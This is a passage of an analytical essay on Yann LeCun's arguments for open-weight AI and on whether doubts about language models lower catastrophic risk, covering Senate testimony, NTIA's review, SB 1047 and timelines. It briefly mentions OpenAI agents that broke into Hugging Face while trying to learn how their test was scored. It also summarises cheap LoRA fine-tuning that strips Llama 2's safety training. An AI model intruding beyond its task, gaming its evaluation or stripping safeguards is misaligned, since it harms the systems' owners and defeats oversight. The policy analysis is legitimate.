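LeCun told the senators that he expected people to use AI for bad ends, such as phishing and misinformation, as well as good ones. He recommended sharing "current" technologies but conceded that not every model "can or should be open sourced". His testimony implies that Llama wasn't dangerous, but this depends on the doubtful assumption that a model below human level can't do great harm.

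### Reasons that don't depend on weak models

In his testimony, LeCun mostly gave other reasons for openness, which would hold even if language models were very capable. He argued that outside researchers can test a published model and find its weaknesses, that small businesses can build on tools they couldn't afford to make, and that a handful of companies shouldn't develop AI in secret. He also expected openness to keep the United States ahead, because American developers would improve shared models faster than adversaries could copy them. Elsewhere he has argued that open models let people build assistants for many languages and sets of values, according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

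Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in July 2024 in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied the release of Llama 3.1. He wrote that wide scrutiny would make open models safer. He expected governments and large institutions to counter deliberate misuse, because they could run the same models on far more computers than a criminal could. He also thought closing American models would mostly hurt start-ups and universities, since hostile states are good at stealing secrets and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive.

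Zuckerberg also had business reasons for releasing the weights. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones, and he noted that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* reported that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, said Llama 2 didn't qualify because Meta restricted how people could use it.

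Some of these reasons have held up well. Much of the research that tests LeCun's claims about world models depends on published weights, including Gurnee and Tegmark's probes of Llama 2. Open weights have also helped defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, it first tried a commercial model, but the provider's safeguards blocked the work, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

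The comparison with open-source software is weaker. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, users install the corrected version because they want to be safe. Someone misusing a language model has no reason to install a version that refuses to help. Scrutiny can therefore improve the next model, but it can't fix copies of the last one that malicious users already have.

The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, pressed LeCun on a similar point. According to the transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024), he warned that publishing trained weights helps foreign governments as well as researchers and hobbyists. He said talk of democratising access reminded him of early social media companies, which had promised to work out guardrails later and, in his view, never did.

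LeCun answered that the models released so far were "basic infrastructure", like the software that runs the internet. He said they weren't particularly useful on their own and people had to customise them for each purpose. But customising a model is also how someone would adapt it for a harmful purpose.

Another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, accepted the comparison for basic standards such as internet protocols but doubted that it applied to specific, powerful models. He preferred access through an API, which lets customers use a model while it stays on the company's computers. The company can then set and enforce rules. OpenAI, for example, didn't let developers in China use ChatGPT.

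### Publishing can't be undone

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reversed that training with one graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards the largest version refused about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in their tests. The method trains a small set of added parameters on examples of a model complying with such requests, so it costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

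People can also get around the safeguards on closed models, usually with cleverly written prompts. The company can respond by blocking the prompt, closing the account or withdrawing the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can do none of these things.

Suppose criminals discover a harmful use for a model, and it does the same amount of damage each month. A company that runs the model itself might stop them after one month. A published model would stay useful to them until something better replaced it, perhaps two years later, and would do 24 times as much damage. For the expected damage to be equal, such a discovery would have to be 24 times less likely for the published model.

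The figures are invented, and the real ratio could be much smaller. Companies don't always notice misuse within a month, and closed weights can leak. Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, and its weights were on the open internet about a week later. But a developer that publishes a model's weights still needs better evidence of its safety than one that can withdraw the model.

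### Added risk

The harm from releasing a model's weights is best judged by how much the release adds to what people could already do. A fraudster who writes phishing emails with Llama might otherwise have used a closed chatbot or a template, so the release isn't necessarily to blame for every harm someone does with the model.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, built its review of open weights around this question. President Biden had ordered the review in October 2023, and 332 organisations and individuals sent comments. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counts as "marginal", or added, only if it meets all of these conditions:

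- It is greater when the weights are public than when the same kind of model is closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or less capable AI.
- It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

On this test the release of Llama 2 looks defensible. NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. It was less sure about hacking. It noted that Llama 2 may have helped attackers download employees' login details, but thought that language models might only continue a years-long trend of hacking tools becoming easier to obtain.

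NTIA concluded that the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, leaving developers free to publish in the meantime. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) presented this as support for making powerful models widely available. In the more cautious full text, the agency acknowledged that it could say relatively little about future releases.

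NTIA's last condition can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Suppose each new open model lets an attacker do 10 per cent more than the best earlier one. Each release looks harmless compared with the one before, but after ten releases attackers can do about 2.6 times as much as at the start (1.1^10). NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to publish another.

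A developer can avoid this by comparing each new model with a fixed starting point. It should also count its own past releases. This matters for Meta because Llama was for a time the leading family of open models and did much to set the baseline for other developers.

### Llama in a Chinese military laboratory

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. Their paper, published that June, had six authors from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They had further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and described it as suited to conversation and question-answering in the military field.

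Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy. It added that a single outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in the technology. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president for AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could have achieved much.

The first part of Meta's reply confirms Warner's worry, because Meta had a rule against military use but no way to enforce it on a copy in Beijing. The rest of the reply, about added risk, is probably right. The model was small and old, Chinese companies had better ones by then, and the paper didn't show that the army had put ChatBIT into service. The report is good evidence that a licence doesn't stop a determined user, but it gives little reason to think Llama changed anyone's military strength.

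It also tests LeCun's argument that openness would keep America ahead. An adversary that builds on last year's Llama may still be behind, as he expected, but it is more advanced than it would have been without the model. Whether openness helps America or the adversary more depends on how quickly each side can use what the other publishes. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

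### "Not dangerous yet"

LeCun's premise about current models can support publishing a particular model at a particular time, but it doesn't apply to the next one. To argue against regulation, he needed a premise that also covered future models.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. LeCun campaigned against it on X. He argued that governments should regulate products, not research, and that making developers liable for what others built with their technology would end open release. He had opposed regulating AI research before, writing that people who want to do so must think the researchers are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil, The Decoder reported.

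His point about liability has some force. A company can't easily show that it took reasonable care if a stranger can remove the model's safeguards for $200. Without some protection for open developers, a bill like this could have led companies to keep their largest models closed.

But SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, at a cost of more than $100 million. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken 3.8 × 10^25, or 38 per cent of that threshold, so the bill would not have applied to any Llama then in existence. Its opponents therefore couldn't rely on the argument that current models were weak. They had to claim that much larger models would be safe to publish too, and LeCun's evidence for that was his prediction that scaling language models leads to a dead end.

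Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the largest ones. LeCun had also opposed the bill, but this argument counts against his view that danger requires general intelligence.

### How far behind open models are

The gap between open and closed models shows how soon the argument could stop holding. If open models are a year behind, saying that they are harmless today amounts to saying that closed models were harmless a year ago.

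In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones at about 18 months in a comment that NTIA cited. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months on its index of general capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a gap of less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to NDTV. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of a few months in computer security, according to The Decoder's July 2026 article *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

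These estimates measure different things, so they don't form a trend line. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are, because a developer can train a model for well-known tests, or on a stronger model's answers (called distillation), without matching the stronger model in everyday use. Still, the recent figures are all well below 18 months.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how a lag in months translates into a difference in ability. If the best models' horizon doubles every seven months, a model 18 months behind has a horizon about a sixth as long. If it doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, a model four months behind has a horizon half as long.

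Open developers can therefore keep saying, correctly, that their models are weaker than the best closed ones, even as the open models pass any fixed level of danger. Claude Mythos Preview first completed the Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network in April 2026. If open models lag by a few months, they would reach about that level within the same year, and their safeguards would be easy to remove.

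The lag does give organisations time to prepare. NTIA suggested treating the abilities of closed models as a warning of what open ones will do months or years later, and recommended that the government measure the interval. If a closed model can find a new class of software flaw, organisations have until an open model catches up to fix their systems. A few months may be enough for a software company with a good security team, but not for vaccine developers.

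NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may come only after somebody has released the dangerous weights. Testing models before release would avoid this if the testers first removed the safeguards, as an attacker would.

### How Meta's policy changed

Meta never committed to publishing everything. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said the company would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made doing so irresponsible. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, turned this into a rule for weapons and cyberattacks. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and would stop developing one that uniquely made a catastrophe possible. Because of the word "uniquely", the added-risk test applies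 to the second condition, and a model that only repeats what other tools offer doesn't meet it.

In July 2025, while LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist, Zuckerberg published a letter on what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

| Date | Model | Access |
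|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Approved researchers only, until the weights leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Free download, with limits on use |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Free download, with limits on use |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Free download of two models, with limits on use |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta kept the weights |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights published |

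The Muse models were the first from a new group under Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg hired in 2025 to run Meta's AI work. Meta sells access to them through an API. In 2024 Zuckerberg had said Meta could afford to release its models openly because it didn't sell access to them, which is no longer true.

It is hard to tell how much of the change came from concern about safety. Meta has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI, which gives it a plain commercial motive to charge for its best model, and competitors had been free to study and adapt Llama. With Muse Glimmer, Meta returned to publishing weights for at least some models. It now decides case by case, as LeCun's testimony allowed, and those decisions require more than a general argument that language models are harmless.

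### The quarrel with Amodei

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against Chinese open models, and a White House official said Moonshot had improperly used American models to build K3. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

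Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that some people, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to hobble cheaper competitors. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless because those businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

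He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He refused to sign the letter because it claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might need far less time than the people making a vaccine. The Hugging Face investigation supports the letter's claim about defenders in computer security, but it isn't evidence against his point about biology.

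*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that LeCun had already called Amodei "deluded" in a Fortune interview. On 22 November LeCun went further, writing on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, a 2019 model, so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic, and called it "a new form of medieval obscurantism". NDTV notes, however, that a sultan authorised an Arabic-script press in 1727 and that historians dispute some accounts of the earlier bans.

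Faisal reports that LeCun was replying to a clip of Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Russell and Bengio testified at the same hearing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Amodei told the senators that when a company releases a model in an uncontrolled way, what happens next is "entirely out of your hands". But he also said that open-source AI was beneficial in most scientific fields, and that the open models then available carried relatively limited risks.

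So a week after Meta released Llama 2, Amodei and LeCun broadly agreed about the danger of models like it. They disagreed about where more powerful models would lead, and no fact about Llama 2 could settle that. LeCun's appeal to motive doesn't settle it either. Anthropic does profit if customers avoid open models, and according to Faisal it had just raised $81 billion in a stock market listing. But Meta also had commercial reasons for openness in 2023, and LeCun argued for it as a Meta employee.

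A better version of LeCun's complaint is that mandatory testing could keep the strongest open models off the market while similar closed ones stayed on sale, even without a law banning open weights. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a fair test has to judge it without them. A closed model with the same abilities might pass because its owner can monitor customers and cut them off. Amodei would presumably answer that the two kinds of release differ in risk. He also mentioned research on training methods that might make open models safer, which could narrow the difference.

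According to Faisal, Amodei hadn't replied by 25 November. The next day he published a long post answering a different accusation, that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). In 2023 LeCun accepted that some models shouldn't be open, but his testimony didn't explain how to tell which ones. Amodei has since proposed a way to decide, but LeCun's November post doesn't discuss it.

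## Do doubts about language models lower the risk or postpone it?

LeCun thinks machines will one day match people in every domain, and his company hopes to help build them. Even if language models never become dangerous, people will still have to deal with whatever replaces them. If he is right about language models, how much that lowers the total risk depends on when the replacements arrive and how dangerous they are.

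### Adding up the risk

To estimate the total, choose a date and ask which architecture will first produce a system able to cause a catastrophe, or to help someone cause one. The risk up to that date is a sum over all the architectures:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(architecture comes first) × P(catastrophe if it comes first)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that language models come first by 2060, a 30 per cent chance that another architecture does, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds such a system by then. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whichever comes first, the total is

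0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09, or 9 per cent

If LeCun convinces this person that language models will never become dangerously intelligent, the 60 per cent must be reassigned, because the chances must still add up to 100. If 50 points go to other architectures and 10 to "neither", the total risk falls only to 8 per cent. The table shows this case and some others, all with invented figures.

| View | Language model first | Another architecture first | Neither by the date | Catastrophe if a dangerous system arrives | Total risk |
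|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models will probably get there | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| They won't, but a successor probably will | 0% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| The successor will be safer | 0% | 80% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| The successor will come late | 0% | 30% | 70% | 10% | 3% |
| The successor will be more dangerous | 0% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 16% |

If the conditional risk stays at 10 per cent, halving the original total requires moving 45 of the 60 points to "neither". So a sceptic who wants to reassure people must show that successors will arrive very late or be safer.

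The total risk also depends on the date chosen. Suppose a sceptic gives successors a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, 80 per cent by 2060 and 95 per cent by 2100. At a 10 per cent conditional risk, the total risk is 2 per cent by 2035, 8 per cent by 2060 and 9.5 per cent by 2100. On these figures, doubts about language models postpone the risk without removing much of it, unless the conditional risk falls in the meantime.

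The conditional risk includes misuse as well as loss of control, so a safer design that reduced only loss of control would have to reduce it a great deal. Suppose misuse accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points and loss of control for 6. If guardrails halved the risk of losing control and did nothing about misuse, the conditional risk would fall to 7 per cent and the total risk to 5.6 per cent. To bring the total down to 4 per cent, they would have to cut the loss-of-control part from 6 points to 1. Guardrails might prevent some misuse, but anyone with a copy of the software could delete a guardrail term, and AMI Labs intends to prioritise publishing its code.

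LeCun's estimates would differ from every row in the table. He said in 2023 that language models would be unsafe if scaling took them to human level, and he thinks their successors can be very safe. Suppose he put the conditional risk at 50 per cent for language models and 0.1 per cent for successors. Someone who accepted those figures but still thought language models would probably come first would estimate the total risk at about 30 per cent. Sharing LeCun's doubts about language models would cut that estimate to 0.08 per cent.

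On these figures his doubts greatly reduce the total risk, but only because the successors' conditional risk is assumed to be 0.1 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the total goes back up to 8 per cent. The evidence on planners that exploit errors in their own models gives little reason to assume a figure as low as 0.1 per cent for a design that nobody has finished.

### LeCun's own dates

LeCun can't easily argue that the successors will come very late, because he expects them fairly soon. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that a new paradigm for AI would emerge within three to five years, according to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. He said it would lead to systems that can plan and predict the consequences of their actions, and that the coming decade might be the decade of robotics. That November, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that such systems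 might take about ten years to mature.

LeCun was more cautious at Brown University in April 2026. He would promise only confidence, within five years, that the field was on a good path. He said that the work was "almost certainly much harder than we think", and that it always had been in 70 years of AI research.

| When he said it | What he expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Better designs replace language models | 2028 |
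| January 2025 | A new paradigm emerges | 2028 to 2030 |
| Reported November 2025 | World-model systems mature | About 2035 |
| April 2026 | At best, confidence in a good path to human-level intelligence | 2031 |

These are different milestones, so they don't form a proper trend. But a new paradigm and confidence in a good path are fairly similar, and the earliest date for something of that kind moved from 2028 to 2031 in under three years. That makes LeCun's forecasts a poor guide to when the successors will arrive. His caution at Brown still carries some weight, because as chairman of a new company he has good reasons to sound hopeful about its technology.

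World models that mature in the late 2030s would arrive well before 2060, even with some delay. LeCun has given no sign that he expects everyone working on them, including his own company, to fail for decades. His remaining argument is therefore that the successors to language models will be safer.

### "Long" timelines have become short

Other sceptics have moved their dates earlier too. In *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner points out how much the meanings of "short" and "long" have changed. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines argued that there was a real chance of human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within about 30. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.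 Industry leaders and traditional sceptics now mostly give dates between three and twenty years away.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as someone with a long timeline today. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. By contrast, Amodei wrote in early 2025 that AI would resemble a country of highly intelligent people "almost certainly no later than 2030". LeCun mocked this idea when he told his Paris audience in June 2026 that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", as Observer reported. He and Amodei may disagree about dates by only five or ten years.

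A commenter on the forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* objected that timelines have shortened only among the people Toner knows. The commenter described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI would soon replace them, and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter allowed that the physicists may not have known the latest systems, but added that people in technology may not know how hard physics is.

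Surveys support a middle view. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of an expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute set a high standard, requiring an AI to be better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

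Combining those answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. With the 10 per cent conditional risk from the worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent by 2050 and 8 per cent by 2100. These forecasters expect much slower progress than the leading laboratories do, but their dates still leave a large risk within the lifetimes of people now at school. The danger could also come sooner than they expect, because a system might enable a catastrophe without meeting the institute's standard.

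In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to the common argument that general intelligence must be far away because language models can't reach it and AI therefore needs a new paradigm. Alexander thinks this conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are right, because the delay depends on how much of the paradigm has to be new. He lists landmarks from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to chatbots (2022) and written reasoning (2024).

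LeCun's design shares most of that history. It uses deep neural networks that learn by prediction, and the encoder in V-JEPA 2 is a transformer. If his approach lacks an idea about as big as written reasoning, someone might find it in a few years, but closing a gap as big as the one between the 1950s and 2010 could take decades. Alexander's list includes only ideas that worked, so it doesn't show how long researchers usually spend on ideas that fail.

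### What extra time is worth

A delay can still save lives, and people who fear AI usually want a longer one. Toner lists the preparations that people who expected advanced AI soon used to call for, such as safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security against the theft of models. They expected this work to take years or decades. Testing LeCun's guardrails repeatedly would also take time.

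Suppose each year of preparation reduces the conditional risk by 5 per cent of its current value. After ten years, a 10 per cent risk would fall to about 6 per cent (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6), and the sceptic's total of 8 per cent would fall to 4.8 per cent. Halving the risk at that rate would take 13 or 14 years, somewhat longer than LeCun expects world models to take to mature. If people stopped preparing because of the delay, the conditional risk would stay at 10 per cent.

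Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's intrinsic cost, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never reach superintelligence but that a successor will, "probably" in 5 to 25 years. He complains that many people treat general intelligence as either a few years away or pure hype. He argues that a danger 25 years away still calls for urgent work now, since governments already plan that far ahead for climate change and infrastructure. He also warns that AI can change a lot in five years, which by his dating is all it took to get from the first language models to GPT-4.

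In his earlier critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes wrote that LeCun's public statements gave a strong impression that he opposed research on how to make such systems care about people. He asked LeCun to correct that impression if it was wrong. LeCun has since named submission and empathy as essential guardrails, so he evidently thinks the subject matters. But someone with "zero concerns" is unlikely to persuade others to spend the extra years on safety.

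Doubts about language models can also speed up the development of their successors by drawing money and researchers to the alternatives. AMI Labs raised a billion dollars on the basis of such doubts. Byrnes thinks campaigners against AI make this worse by aiming nearly all their criticism at language models. Researchers trying to replace those models can then agree with the campaigners and present their own work as the safe option, often with words such as "controllability". AMI Labs describes the systems it wants to build as "controllable and safe". Byrnes considers most of these researchers sincere but mistaken.

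### Computing power waiting for an algorithm

A delay might also make the successor's arrival more sudden. While researchers look for a better algorithm, companies keep building data centres for language models, and whoever finds the algorithm could run it on that hardware at once. Researchers call this a compute overhang. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, a five-year delay would give the inventor 32 times as much as today. The first working version might then be very capable, leaving less time for the step-by-step correction LeCun relies on.

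Byrnes thinks a successor to language models might need very little computing power. He takes the human brain as proof that a more efficient learning algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and one brain design, small enough for the genome to specify, let people invent both farming and rockets. He guesses that developers could train a system to human level with a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10^22 calculations, which ten Nvidia H100 chips could do in a little over three weeks at 10^15 calculations per second each.

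If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That is 5,000 times as many as this system would need, so a similar law would not cover it.

Byrnes also expects the last stage to be quick. Language models learn mostly by imitating people, which gives them human knowledge quickly but helps them less in going beyond it. He compares their successor to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which taught itself from scratch. He argues that a system able to reach human level on its own can go beyond it with little extra work. He estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. The system might become dangerous while its developers were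 still experimenting, with no weaker version in public use to give a warning.

Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90 per cent. Byrnes expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous, so nearly all of that risk must come from their successors.

His estimate of the computing power is the weakest part of the argument, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but the first version engineers find could be thousands of times less efficient.

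The first long reply under the essay makes this objection. Its author expects weaker versions of any new paradigm to come first, on very large computers, and expects developers to combine them with language models to get useful results sooner. The author also expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. Byrnes's appeal to a simple core doesn't settle how fast development would go either. The author writes that a 30-page guide could explain most of what matters in a modern language model, but that developing such a model took many years.

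The reply also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. Its author estimates that going from a skilled human player to far beyond the best one would take 30 to 300 times more computing power, if developers tuned the program for each scale. In general, the author expects lower returns around the level of top human experts, at a rate that would make the same climb take roughly 40,000 times more computing power.

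The 32-fold increase from a five-year delay would cover the climb at the bottom of the AlphaZero range, but only a small part of the climb at the lower returns. So the strength of the overhang argument depends on whether intelligence in general scales as fast as skill at Go did, and nobody knows whether it would in an architecture that doesn't exist yet. Even on the reply's account, leftover data centres would let developers scale up a new method faster, so there would probably be some warning, but less than if they had to build the hardware first.

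### Would safety work carry over?

Safety research helps only if it applies to the system that eventually becomes dangerous. Much of today's research is specific to language models. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and monitors read the reasoning that models write out before they act. The planner LeCun proposes would compare lists of numbers that represent predicted states, so it would leave no written reasoning.

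Byrnes told a commenter on his critique of LeCun that he reads plenty of research on making language models safe but mostly doesn't find it relevant to systems with a world model and a critic. His example was the "waluigi effect", in which a chatbot trained to play one character can slip into playing its opposite. This matters a great deal for a system that imitates text, but it doesn't apply to a planner that minimises a cost, because the planner isn't playing a character.

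Another commenter there suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's internal states into readable text. The commenter didn't know how to train them alongside the critic, but thought engineers could probably solve that. Some existing tools should transfer anyway. Researchers have already used the same kind of probe on both video world models and language models, and sandboxes, incident reports and liability laws could apply to any agent. Pre-release tests might be less useful, because a system that keeps learning could fail at something during the test and learn to do it a month later.

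LeCun's planner is also closer than a language model to the kind of AI people have traditionally feared, such as Russell's coffee robot, which pursues its one goal literally. Language models get most of their behaviour from human text, which includes many ordinary assumptions about what people don't do. A planner has only the limits that its cost terms and constraints express. Byrnes notes that many safety researchers now treat the literal-minded machine as something of a joke, but he still expects the next kind of AI to be literal-minded.

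The difference is one of degree, because developers also train language models by trial and error on tasks with a score. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find out how their test was scored. LeCun would say explicit goals are an advantage, since engineers can read and change them. That makes a planner safer only if the engineers can write the goals and guardrails well enough.

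LeCun and Byrnes both think that language models are the wrong approach and that a system with a world model, a critic and built-in drives could reach human level, possibly in the 2030s. But LeCun says he isn't worried at all, while Byrnes expects a catastrophe. They disagree about how fast such a system would improve and how hard it is to give it good motives, and evidence about language models' planning or memory won't settle either question.

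### Language models as researchers

Language models could also speed up the search for their replacement. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

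Both companies measured their own products, and Anthropic had its own models do the ratings. More than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

An outside test had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. METR's November assessment likewise found models weaker at work that needs judgement.

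Anthropic's figure would imply only a modest speed-up by itself. If agents did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, ten years of research would take a little over seven. If agents did 80 per cent, it would take two. The actual speed-up at either share would be smaller, because supervising the agents takes time and experiments still have to run. Anthropic's agents also work mainly on language models, a field with established methods, whereas finding a new architecture may depend more on judgement than on engineering.

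Byrnes expects language models to remain a research tool, like programming software and search engines. He adds that if they did discover the new paradigm, it wouldn't change his view much, because he is worried about what happens afterward. But research on successors includes a lot of routine engineering. For example, Balestriero and LeCun tested LeJEPA on more than 60 network designs, and agents already do that kind of work well.

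Faster research would weaken the sceptic's best reply, which is that successors will come late. In the table, the sceptic who expected a late successor gave it a 30 per cent chance of arriving by the date. If help from language models raised that chance to 50 per cent, the total risk would rise from 3 to 5 per cent, even though no language model had become dangerous.

### Systems that combine both

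The architecture that replaces today's language models may still include a language model. Language models can already pass planning tasks to other software, and the V-JEPA 2 team has suggested connecting a language model to the team's world model. LeCun might not count such a system as a pure language model, so he could be right that language models never become dangerous even if a system built around one did.

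Someone who counts combined systems separately might give language models alone a 10 per cent chance of coming first, combined systems 55, other architectures 15 and "neither" 20. Separating them doesn't change the total risk, which is still 8 per cent if the conditional risk stays at 10 per cent.

A combined system could have the language model's knowledge of software and people and the planner's ability to search for the best plan. It might arrive sooner than a successor that had to learn everything from video. But gradual combination would probably produce weaker versions first, as predicted in the reply to Byrnes, and people could learn from their failures. More of the existing safety work would also apply, at least to the part that handles language.

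If the language model in such a system could also send emails or run commands directly, those actions would bypass the planner, so its guardrails would cover less of the system than LeCun intends.
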